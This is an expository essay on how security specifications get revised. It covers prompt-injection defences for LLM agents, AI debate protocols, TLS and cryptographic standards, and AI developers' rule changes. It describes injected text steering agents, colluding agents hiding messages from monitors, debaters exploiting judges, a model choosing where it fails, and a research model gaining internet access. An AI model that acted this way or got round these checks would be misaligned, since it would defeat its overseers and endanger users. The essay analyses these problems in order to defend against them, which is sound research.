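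An attacker can choose a system whose users often make the kind of request that lets the attack work, and can write the planted text to survive summarising. The 0.2% is therefore an estimate for these tasks and attacks, and could be far too low for others. The unprotected 12.9% is also an average of very different figures, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to zero for GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the figure for GPT-5.5 may be zero only because the benchmark's attacks are too weak for that model.

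Multi-CaMeL splits each request between agents into two parts, an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of variables that it can use but not read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. For example, the coordinator would write "Send the provided summary to Julie" and put the summary in a variable. No attack succeeded in 949 attempts on any model, but a true success rate of up to 0.4% per model could produce the same result by luck. The stronger evidence is the argument that untrusted text can no longer reach a planner. That argument assumes that the interpreter tracks dependencies correctly, and multi-CaMeL inherits the fault with skipped lines of code that Garby and colleagues found. It avoids the leak through retries because it doesn't retry.

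*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that security does not compose, meaning that agents that are secure individually may not be secure together. Some of its examples would remain possible after any repair to the interface. Two colluding agents, for instance, could hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and multi-CaMeL would pass them on like any others.

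### What the repairs cost in usefulness

Researchers responded to these findings in four ways. They strengthened the goal, assumed a stronger adversary, narrowed the claim or changed an interface.

Noninterference and data-flow integrity are stronger goals. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proposes another, which requires separate authority for each important field in a tool call, for the effect of the call, and for making the call at all. Even if a tool's name comes from a trusted list, the choice counts as untrusted when a stranger's text led the agent to make it, which would rule out much branch steering. In a test on 400 coding tasks, the system let no unauthorised action through and safely completed 231. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL's goal from single calls to whole plans. Their checker can require, for example, that no mail is sent until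 the user has approved it, and it rejects any plan that breaks this rule before any tool runs. It simplifies loops, so it may also reject some safe plans.

A stronger adversary might control the planning model. LLMbda's guarantee covers this case if plans contain no endorsements, because the checks are in the tools. *PACE* (2026) lets the attacker write the tool descriptions that the agent relies on, but makes a narrower claim. It states how far the system falls short of noninterference.

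| Repair | Example | Measured cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger goal | Noninterference with endorsement | None detectable, compared with CaMeL without policies | Attacks through endorsed data |
| Stronger goal | COBRA's branch constraints | With Claude Sonnet 5, completed tasks fall from 51% to 39% | Harmful wording, dishonest servers, wrong constraints |
| Stronger adversary | Noninterference without endorsement | 10 to 13 percentage points fewer tasks than with endorsement | Wrong labels or missing checks in the tools |
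| Narrower claim | CaMeL's exclusion of payments that a document dictates | None | The excluded attack |
| New interface | Multi-CaMeL | 3 points fewer than with CaMeL on each agent | Branch steering |

The performance losses were measured on different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the repairs. COBRA's figure also includes the loss from planning without seeing untrusted data, which CaMeL already had. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured that loss separately on industrial maintenance tasks. Putting CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL's reduction was 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL's further reduction was 0.85. On this evidence, the original property reduced task completion much more than the repair to its interface did, and both losses shrink as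 models get better at planning.

For the email agent, the company could adopt multi-CaMeL's interface with little extra overhead if it already uses CaMeL. Payments and addresses that come from documents are harder to protect, because labels can show that an account number came from a stranger's file but not whether the user would have wanted to pay it. The remaining option is for the agent to ask the user. In a small test of COBRA, a simulated user answered the agent's questions on 11 tasks that lacked a value such as a delivery address. When the user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10 of the 11 tasks and no attack succeeded. When the user told it to use the address on file, it stopped every time, even if nobody had tampered with the file.

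## Revising a protocol when the AI is the adversary: the case of debate

CaMeL protects an agent from outside attackers, but a model can also become an adversary to the people who train it. If a model earns reward whenever a human judge approves its answer, it may learn to give answers that only look right. This gets harder to prevent as models take on work that the judge can't check. Debate is a proposed solution, and researchers have revised its definition several times since 2018.

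### Two debaters and a weaker judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AIs answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear everything about both places, because each debater should pick the strongest reply it can find.

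The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could establish this for a given setting, but they also proved a theorem about an idealised version in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. This judge can answer questions in the class NP by checking a solution supplied by one AI. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

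For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are really 25. She then has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 above. Bob points to the upper half, which has only 10. They keep halving the range, and after at most seven rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

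Bob has to know which half is wrong. He can count the primes up to 100, but counting the primes with up to 200 digits would have taken roughly 10^100 steps with the best method known in 2018. The theorem doesn't account for this difficulty because it sets no limit on the debaters' computing power. Irving and colleagues called such results analogies and didn't expect trained models to solve everything in PSPACE. In a small experiment, debate raised a judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when the judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit.

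### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup* how a team at OpenAI tested debate in 2019 with people in all the roles. One debater argued for the right answer to a physics question and the other for a wrong one, before judges who were not experts. The dishonest debaters found weaknesses in the rules, and the team revised them in response. For instance, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. The team therefore let the opponent question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the statement and so doesn't know how the debate continued. This rule, called cross-examination, also extended the theorem to an even larger class of problems, but still only for debaters with unlimited computing power.

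Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a problem the team could not fix, which it calls obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can present a long argument for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that some step is wrong but neither can find it. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic could say the same about a correct long argument, so the judge has no good way to tell the two apart. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they had been studying.

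Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with prime factors. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If 15 were prime, 2^14 would leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 15, but it leaves 4. For a large enough number, such a test is still quick, but nobody knows a feasible way to find the factors. A debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim that each range contains none. An honest opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to recognise this trick, but saw no comparable warning sign in the physics arguments.

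The 2018 theorem is still correct, because perfect play includes finding the flaw, but it is much less relevant to real debaters, who can't play perfectly. Barnes and Christiano had never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they had hoped that a model's own concepts would let it find its way through arguments too large to write down. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can make random choices. An AI could justify those conclusions without a debate by writing out the whole argument.

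This definition overestimated the honest party, whereas most of the revisions in cryptography corrected definitions that underestimated the adversary. Cryptographers usually avoid overestimating the honest party because their syntax requires honest users to run efficient algorithms.

### Limiting the honest debater

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, added the missing limit to the definition by requiring an honest debater to have a winning strategy that runs in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The definition also includes the number of times the judge consults a person, which ideally stays the same however long the task is.

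Suppose the task is to check a long contract, which takes a million small steps. One debater writes out the result of every step. The other can repeat the steps and point to one that is wrong, and a person checks only that step. For a computation with T steps that uses memory S, the honest debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, the judge's work grows in proportion to S log T, and the number of human judgements is constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for human judgements that vary at random, and formalised it in Lean.

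The 2023 protocol adds the assumption that the models can write out a complete argument that people could check if they had enough time. The assumption may fail when a model reaches an answer quickly by using concepts that people don't share, because an argument in human terms might be far too long to write. The protocol avoids obfuscated arguments by giving up on the large arguments in which they occur.

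The protocol uses two debaters because the best-known theorems about checking a single powerful prover are false when the computation consults a black box, such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless extends efficient single-prover protocols to such computations, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) returned to arguments too large to write out, but no longer required the critic to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim in turn. The protocol then compares Bob's estimate with the probability implied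 by his estimates for the new subclaims or, in the last round, with a person's judgement. Alice gains if she predicted the direction of the error correctly and loses if she didn't.

Suppose Alice gives ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob can say that each has a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point. She therefore gains very little from an obfuscated argument.

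The main theorem has two parts:

- **Soundness:** whatever strategy Alice uses, some estimator can limit her average reward to roughly what her share of correct answers earns.
- **Completeness:** an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, provided she can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable. An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the probability of the conclusion by much.

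Together they imply that if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob always responds well to Alice's strategy, Alice answers nearly every question correctly. Soundness does not require stability, so if an argument is unstable, the protocol may fail to reward a correct answer but won't reward a wrong one.

The soundness proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof constructs him using the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute. The bound on his size also grows at least fourfold with each additional subclaim per round. The guarantee is about average reward, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question. In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving added that Bob has to know what Alice knows, which is reasonable if they are copies of the same model but not if Alice is much stronger.

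### The correction of July 2026

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that their original main theorem was wrong because of their definition of stability. That definition covered only estimates that were nearly right for each subclaim regardless of how earlier subclaims were answered. The corrected definition requires only that the overall probability of each subclaim be nearly right, so it also covers estimates in which uncertainty about different subclaims is linked.

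The difference matters even for three true subclaims whose majority decides the conclusion. Suppose Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. If his doubts are independent, the conclusion has a 2.8% chance of failing. But he could give each of the three pairs a 5% chance that exactly those two are false. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so it still has a 10% chance of being false, but the conclusion now has a 15% chance of failing. The original definition ignored this case because once one subclaim turns out false, Bob gives the next a 50% chance of being false.

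The new definition measures stability by a number ρ, the largest factor by which an error can grow between the subclaims and the conclusion. In this example ρ is 1.5. If the conclusion instead needs all three subclaims, Bob can say that each has a 10% chance of being false and that no two are ever false together. The conclusion then fails with probability 30%, so ρ is 3.

If the last round is worth at most 1, an honest prover is guaranteed an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1) after d rounds of division. With ten rounds, that is about 1/86 for the majority argument and 1/177,147 for the argument that needs every subclaim. The second argument has 3^10 = 59,049 final steps, so the protocol's training signal is no stronger than that from checking one of those steps at random. Many mathematical proofs are like the second argument, since a single wrong step invalidates them.

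Researchers found this fault by analysis rather than through an attack, as with the error in the 2012 definition for SSH. UK AISI had already asked whether this was the right notion of stability and warned that most computations include at least one unstable step.

The 2025 paper suggested making arguments stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence for each claim. But the protocol can't check whether the evidence is independent. If ten reports all repeat one mistaken source, the vote will confirm the mistake. The method therefore needs independent evidence to be safe as well as useful.

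In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that are large and fragile, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The corrected theorem supports her view, because its guarantee is weakest for fragile arguments.

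The 2025 revision also weakened the protection against powerful opponents. An honest debater in the 2023 protocol can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power, but an honest estimator in the 2025 version needs more computing power than the prover it faces.

| Version | Honest side | Dishonest side | What a correct answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Unlimited computing power | Unlimited | An argument that perfect play can settle |
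| 2023 | Limited | Unlimited | A complete argument, short enough to write out |
| 2025, corrected in 2026 | Limited, with more for the estimator than for the prover | Limited for a prover, unlimited for an estimator | A stable argument whose subclaims the prover can answer |

### Proposing a strategy and trying to refute it

In 2021, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that made searching for counterexamples its normal way of working. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe this search as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train a model, and a breaker, who describes a possible situation in which the method would fail. The builder then revises the method or starts again.

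The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the cameras will show. Its owners want to know whether the diamond is there. The builder proposes training a second model, the reporter, to answer this question on cases where people know the answer. The breaker replies that the reporter might learn to say what a person watching the cameras would believe. Such a reporter would be right in every training case but wrong if a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

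The builder might then penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that imitating a person's beliefs is more complicated than reporting what the AI knows. The breaker answers that translating the AI's knowledge into human terms could be even more complicated. The breaker only has to describe a plausible failure, without showing that it is likely. ARC published the problem without a solution.

### The worst case and the usual case

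Considering the worst case makes sense when the adversary is the trained model. Learning theory typically guarantees that a model succeeds in all but a small fraction of cases, and treats the failures as random. UK AISI points out that a sufficiently advanced model could control where it fails. If the email agent mishandles one message in 10,000 at random, most of its mistakes will be trivial. If it can control which one, it may mishandle the message where a mistake does the most damage. UK AISI also doubts that experiments on current models alone can provide enough evidence about later ones. Finding a counterexample on paper takes few resources and doesn't require building a dangerous model first.

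Critics object that this standard discards methods that would work on every model anyone actually trains. Barnes herself lists two main hopes for debate, one of which is that obfuscated arguments rarely arise in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite several experiments in which debates between language models showed some signs of making judges more accurate. But Irving thinks the experiments since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem.

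Newer experiments have trained the debaters to win. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first end-to-end test of prover-estimator debate with language models trained by reinforcement learning, using reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported misaligned incentives. A July 2026 research update, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, reported both better answers and debaters that exploited the judge. These results justify further work on debate, but they don't justify treating a debater's victory as proof that its answer is correct.

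A conceivable failure is not enough reason to abandon a method, as the critics rightly say. Cryptographers can use pessimistic definitions for basic components because some schemes seem to meet them, whereas UK AISI considers every debate protocol so far insufficient in at least some way. A counterexample is still useful if researchers treat it as an assumption to test. Irving and others had pointed out years before the physics debates that perfect play might be infeasible. The experiments showed that people could often produce such cases in ordinary language, which made the theoretical objection much harder to dismiss.

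## Publishing, versioning and retiring specifications

When Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in July 2026, anyone who had relied on the 2025 theorem needed to know what had changed and which conclusions still held. Standards bodies face the same problem when they revise a protocol that others have built on. TLS, which succeeded SSL and protects web traffic, is a well-documented case. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, took it over in 1996. Its TLS working group at first left most of the analysis until after release, but later did most of it beforehand.

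### Patching after release

Up to TLS 1.2 (2008), the group released each version, waited for researchers to break it, and then patched it. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that a server's reaction to badly padded messages could reveal their contents. In TLS 1.1, the group told implementers to make the processing time almost the same for good and bad padding. The designers knew that a small difference remained but didn't think anyone could exploit it. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited it in an attack called Lucky 13. The definitive patch for OpenSSL, a popular TLS library, took about 500 lines of code. According to *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026), the first attempt to remove the timing difference had introduced an even worse vulnerability.

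The group also ignored Rogaway's 1995 warning against starting each encrypted message with the last block of the previous one, the same weakness that Wei Dai later found in SSH. TLS 1.0 included this feature in 1999, and TLS 1.1 removed it in 2006. But TLS 1.0 was still in wide use in 2011, when Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo used the weakness to steal login cookies from browsers. Many websites responded by switching to the RC4 cipher, which also had known weaknesses. Researchers exploited those too, and the IETF banned RC4 from TLS in 2015.

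The group had some reason to patch instead of redesigning. For example, switching to OAEP would have made new versions incompatible with old ones, so the group kept the padding that Bleichenbacher had attacked. Researchers also earned the most recognition for breaking protocols already in use, so they had little incentive to study drafts.

### Analysis before release

The TLS working group published the first draft of TLS 1.3 in April 2014 and asked researchers to analyse the drafts before the standard was final. It removed the RC4 cipher and other troublesome features. It also separated the handshake, which sets up the keys, from the part of the protocol that uses them, which made proofs easier. By then researchers had better tools, such as Tamarin, which searches for attacks on a model of a protocol with any number of simultaneous sessions.

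In *Revision 10* (October 2015), Scott reported an attack that he and three colleagues had found with Tamarin. A client and server that have connected before can resume with a shared key, without exchanging certificates again. The group planned to let the server ask the client to prove its identity during a resumed connection by signing a hash of the messages so far.

Suppose Alice connects to Charlie, who is dishonest, and Charlie connects to Bob while pretending to be Alice. Both connections then resume. Charlie copies the random numbers from each connection into the other, so the messages match. When Bob asks for proof of identity, Charlie asks Alice for the same proof and forwards her signature, so Bob believes that Charlie is Alice.

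The attack worked because the signature covered only information that Charlie could copy. Draft 11 fixed this by having Alice also sign the server's Finished message, a checksum that depends on the keys of one particular connection.

Another group analysed draft 10 at about the same time and found it secure, because the draft did not yet allow the feature. Scott's team found the flaw by modelling what the working group intended to add next. A company planning to give its email agent a calendar could likewise test the agent's specification with the calendar before adding it.

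The group responded to some findings by limiting its claims without changing the design. TLS 1.3 has a fast mode in which the client sends data in its first message, and an attacker can record that data and send it again. The group kept the fast mode, stated that TLS does not prevent such replays, and added warnings after researchers described a new way to exploit them. The final standard appeared in 2018, more than four years after the first draft.

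### Deciding which changes need a new proof

Once TLS 1.3 was finished, fewer researchers examined proposed changes to it. Connolly (2024) explained in *Proposal* that a proposed extension had stalled because nobody had formally analysed it. The working group, which she helped to chair, had no policy on which changes needed analysis. She noted that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it needs analysis, since a small convenience may require a new security model and a large change may barely affect the existing proofs.

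The TLS Working Group responded by setting up the Formal Analysis Triage Team, a standing panel of experts. The group's *tls-fatt* describes the process, which is still developing. When the group adopts a draft, its chairs decide whether to consult the team. They would probably consult it about a change to how TLS derives keys, but not about a change to a log file's format. The team usually has a month to respond. It can recommend no further analysis, an update to a pen-and-paper proof, or a new model in a particular tool. It deliberates in private but publishes its conclusions. The working group may reject the advice, and a draft can proceed if the team doesn't respond in time.

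The team's first case was the stalled extension. It lets a client and server that already share a secret key add that key to a connection that also uses certificates. The aim is to keep recorded traffic confidential even if a future quantum computer breaks the usual key exchange. According to the approval notice from the IESG, the IETF's steering group, the team raised concerns about the draft's claims on quantum attackers and authentication. *RFC 8773bis status*, a message the chairs sent before a March 2025 meeting, listed several options, including removing the claims about quantum attackers and seeking an analysis and making the text match it.

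The group revised the claims. The resulting standard, Housley's *TLS 1.3 Extension for Using Certificates with an External Pre-Shared Key*, discusses confidentiality separately from authentication and states that the shared key does not improve authentication. A quantum computer could forge the signatures that certificates rely on, whether or not the two sides share a key. But the standard also says the key preserves "some confidentiality and authentication" after such a break, so readers could still disagree about what protection it claims.

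Housley describes his argument that the extension is safe against ordinary attackers as informal. Sardar (2026), in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, confirms that the draft passed without any formal analysis. The extension had stalled in January 2024 because it lacked such an analysis, and it became a standard in July 2026 mainly because its claims had become more modest.

### Complaints about the triage team

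Sardar, who analyses TLS extensions at TU Dresden, complains that a draft's authors can contact the team, but the people doing the formal analysis have to go through the chairs. Sardar says the chairs once changed a request for a "Tamarin-like" analysis into a request for Tamarin itself, and that another draft seemed ready for its final call for comments before anyone had announced which team member would handle it.

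The largest dispute concerned ML-KEM, a method of setting up keys that should resist quantum computers. Sardar estimated that about 25 members opposed a draft that would let TLS use ML-KEM without an older method alongside it. The chairs never sent this draft to the team. Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, explained in February 2026 that TLS already has a place for methods like ML-KEM, and that the team judges changes to the protocol, not the merits of an algorithm. He conceded that the chairs should have announced their decision.

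Sardar wanted the team to review the draft. He argues that combining the two methods is secure unless both are broken, whereas ML-KEM alone is insecure if it is broken. This is a good argument for the combination, but a formal analysis would not settle the whole dispute, because the members also disagree about costs and how likely a break is.

In a reply to Salowey, Preuß Mattsson (2026) identified a fault in the TLS standard. The text discouraged "key reuse" without defining the term, which can have at least three meanings. Many experts in formal analysis had understood that each key would be used to set up only one connection. If a server reuses a key, someone who steals it can decrypt earlier connections too. A proof that assumes fresh keys doesn't cover that server, even though the server complies with the standard. In April 2026, *AUTH48* (Ginoza, 2026) recorded a consensus to prohibit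 the reuse of key shares between connections.

Sardar's proposed template might have exposed this ambiguity earlier. It asks authors to provide four things:

- the real motivation for the change;
- a threat model, including which keys an attacker might obtain;
- informal security goals;
- a diagram of the protocol that shows what each party knows at the start.

Each goal should name its exceptions, as in "message X stays intact unless key Y leaks". Any ambiguity in the threat model, the goals or the diagram counts as an attack, so authors would have to fix it as they would a technical flaw. The template is only one person's proposal and would give authors more work, but it suits AI specifications well because its goals don't have to be mathematical. The email company could write, "An outsider who sends at most 300 emails almost never obtains private data, unless the outsider has practised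 on a copy of the model." Customers would then see the exception, which they could miss in the phrase "no other access".

### Updating, replacing and discouraging

The IETF does not alter a standard after publishing it. It lists corrections separately as errata and makes larger changes in a new document with a new number. The new document's header lists the older documents it affects, under "Updates" if it changes or adds to them but otherwise leaves them in force, and under "Obsoletes" if it replaces them entirely.

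The current text of TLS 1.3 is RFC 9846. It obsoletes six documents, including the 2018 text, and updates two others, according to the RFC Editor's July announcement, *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), in a nearly final proof from May, lists nine technical changes. For example, software must now replace its keys before they have encrypted too much data; the earlier requirement was weaker. The May list does not include the ban on reusing key shares.

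The protocol is still called TLS 1.3 because software that follows the new text can communicate with software that follows the old one, so a product described as supporting TLS 1.3 may follow either text. An AI company creates the same uncertainty when it changes a model's specification but keeps the model's name. A safety claim should therefore identify the exact document as well as the product.

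Even experienced editors can mislabel a document. The abstract of the May proof lists RFC 8422, which concerns older versions of TLS, as both updated and obsolete. The revision history in the IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2025) shows that two reviewers had questioned the labels a year earlier. The final version lists RFC 8422 only as obsolete. Three reviewers also said they had read only the differences from the 2018 text. This saves time on a 137-page document, but it can miss faults like the one Scott found, which arose from how a new feature interacted with an old one.

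The IETF can also discourage something without banning it. The RFC Editor (2025) announced a new mark, "D" for "discouraged", in the official lists of TLS components. Salz and Aviram's document retires TLS 1.2 only for new protocols. They quote the previous guidance, which required support for TLS 1.2 and recommended TLS 1.3, and replace it with a rule that requires TLS 1.3 and makes TLS 1.2 optional. They also list the attacks that justify the change, including Lucky 13.

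Retiring a document doesn't remove the software that follows it. The IETF deprecated SSL 2.0 in 2011, but about 3.5% of roughly 150,000 surveyed web servers still supported it in February 2018. The DROWN attack of 2016 showed that attackers could exploit a server's support for SSL 2.0 to break its newer TLS connections, which put even people who never used SSL 2.0 at risk. Similarly, the email company could release a safer agent and still leak data if the old agent kept its access to the same mailbox.

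### How AI developers revise their rules

AI developers' rules rarely come with proofs, but developers do base claims on them, such as that a model follows its model specification or that the company can contain the model. A revision is more useful to others if the developer identifies the finding that prompted it and then rechecks its earlier claims.

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and keeps dated versions online, so anyone can see how the wording has changed. The reasons for the changes are harder to trace. In October 2025 the company added guidance on users in emotional distress and described it as making longstanding goals more explicit. It is unclear from that description how well earlier models had met those goals. Zhang and colleagues' stress tests found contradictory principles in the Model Spec. Outsiders could more easily check whether OpenAI has resolved a contradiction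 if the company stated which problem each change was meant to fix.

Some failures do not require a new rule. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it flatter users excessively. The Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, but OpenAI acknowledged that none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked it. The case resembles Bleichenbacher's attack, in which the definition was already adequate but the product did not meet it.

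Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models began in 2023 as a list of short principles. In January 2026 the company replaced it with a much longer document that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic argued that a model trained on narrow rules may learn the wrong general lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help might conclude that protecting itself matters more than helping the user. This is a general argument about training, not a report of a particular failure. The changes are so extensive that readers can't compare the versions rule by rule, and test results based on the old principles don't show whether a model follows the new ones.

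Microsoft has published a draft AI code of conduct, which it plans to revise and use to guide development from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) reports that the code puts human control above capability and finishing a task, and requires models to accept shutdown. Of these cases, this is the closest to the approach used for TLS 1.3, because critics can find faults before any model depends on the text. As a first draft, it has no earlier version whose claims need rechecking. But unlike a TLS draft, which researchers could analyse as a protocol, the code's wording alone isn't enough to work out how a model trained on it will behave.

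OpenAI's pause in training is the clearest example of a finding that led to a change of rules. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the new rules. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and the strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, a limit precise enough for testers to check.

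OpenAI now also requires safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews let the company re-examine its claims as a model gains more users. They help less once a model is public, because no later stage requires another review, so a developer also needs a rule for which new findings reopen an old safety case.

### Publishing the attacks

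People outside a company can judge a revision properly only if they know about the attack that prompted it. Scott could post his attack on a public mailing list at little risk, because TLS 1.3 was still a draft. Publishing an attack on a system in use is more dangerous, since criminals may use it before the developers can fix the system.

This problem became more pressing in December 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They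 also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If others can make the same discovery, secrecy mainly delays the people who need to replace the weak schemes. Her argument is strongest when a replacement will take years to deploy, and weaker when vendors can patch the flaw in weeks, because a short delay then protects users and does little harm.

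Restricting a finding also makes it harder to revise specifications correctly. OpenSSH's developers, for example, had to guess the details of the fragment attack. A developer could reduce this problem by publishing which claim has failed before explaining how to break it. Users would then know what to stop relying on, but attackers would also know where to look.

### What a version record should contain

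Suppose the email company extends its threat model to cover attackers who practise on a rented copy of the model. Its record of the new version could look like this, with each entry based on one of the cases above.

| Entry | Email agent, version 2 | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Replaces version 1, which stays online unaltered | Two texts of TLS 1.3 share a version number |
| Finding | An attacker practised on a rented copy of the model | Salz and Aviram list the attacks behind their new rule |
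| Old and new wording | Old: the attacker has no other access. New: the attacker may practise on a copy | Experts understood "key reuse" differently |
| Claims affected | The company withdraws its 1% limit until testers measure it again. The rule about approved addresses stands, because separate code enforces it | Housley separates confidentiality from authentication |
| Analysis | New adaptive attacks, but no new proof of the address rule | The triage team can recommend different amounts of analysis |
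| Retirement | Version 1 agents lose access to all mailboxes on a stated date | SSL 2.0 endangered newer connections |
| Details withheld | The attacker's emails, until a stated date | OpenSSH misjudged an attack it knew too little about |

The affected claims will probably be the hardest thing for the company to list, because customers and other developers may have relied on version 1 without telling anyone. The company can make this easier by numbering its assumptions and asking anyone who cites the guarantee to state which ones they use. Someone who had cited the assumption "no other access" would then know at once that they need to review their own safety case.

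## Judging whether a specification has matured

A company that has just published version 2 of its specification may want to know whether it will soon need a version 3. Cryptographers can rarely tell in advance whether their own definitions will need revision. Rogaway writes that definitions "are best evaluated retrospectively", mainly by how many people use them and whether those people have anything interesting to say. By this measure, the pessimistic definition of a blockcipher is a success because many papers use it.

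Wide use can be misleading evidence that a specification has matured, and it takes years to accumulate. The 2012 definition of online encryption attracted a dozen competition entries before researchers exposed its faults. Early mistakes don't prove that a definition is bad. Rogaway expects them and thinks they take little away from a good definition's value. Anyone who has to judge a specification before it has been used for years needs other evidence.

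### Definitions that agree

Goldwasser and Micali proved that their definition of message privacy was equivalent to alternatives that looked very different. If the same schemes satisfy definitions based on different intuitions, those definitions probably don't depend on an accident of wording. Chosen-ciphertext security and non-malleability are also equivalent in this way.

Versions of an established definition can still differ in their details. Eighteen years after chosen-ciphertext security was defined, Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz discovered that its versions for public-key encryption are not all equivalent (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*). Some versions ban decryption of the target ciphertext from the start, and others only once the adversary has received it. Rogaway would not count this as a failure, because he calls a definition robust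 if its central idea survives such variations, even when they are not interchangeable.

Equivalent definitions may also differ in usefulness. A definition of secure tags may or may not let the adversary ask whether a tag is valid. Bellare, Goldreich and Anton Mityagin proved that, under a strong version of the definition, these requests don't help anyone forge a tag. However, a real device takes time to check a tag, and attackers have exploited that timing. Koblitz and Menezes point out that a designer using a definition without these requests would not think of this danger.

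### Where new attacks land

A definition looks more settled when successful attacks stop forcing changes to it. SIKE failed because its assumption was false and OCB2 because its proof was wrong, so neither failure required changing the definition the scheme was meant to satisfy. Chosen-ciphertext security has also held up well, since side-channel attacks led researchers to add definitions rather than replace it.

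Authenticated encryption has a worse record. Since it was first defined around 2000, cryptographers have written new versions of the definition to deal with repeated nonces, fragmented packets and ciphertexts that decrypt under two keys. In each case people were using the encryption in conditions that the original definition did not cover. A definition can therefore be mature for one use and not for another. If the email company lets its agent make payments, years of good experience with summaries will provide little evidence about the new risk.

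### Differential privacy

The definition of privacy for published data changed after people re-identified supposedly anonymous records. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the hospital records of the governor of Massachusetts by matching records without names to a public voter list, using date of birth, sex and postcode. She and Pierangela Samarati then proposed k-anonymity, which requires each record to look the same as at least k − 1 others in the details an outsider might know.

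This definition does not guarantee privacy under composition, when someone combines separate tables. Suppose two hospitals each publish a table with k = 3, and a neighbour knows that Tom has visited both. In the first table, the three records that could belong to Tom show asthma, diabetes and flu. In the second, they show diabetes, migraine and a fracture. Only diabetes appears in both sets, so the neighbour can infer that Tom has it, even though each table satisfies the definition.

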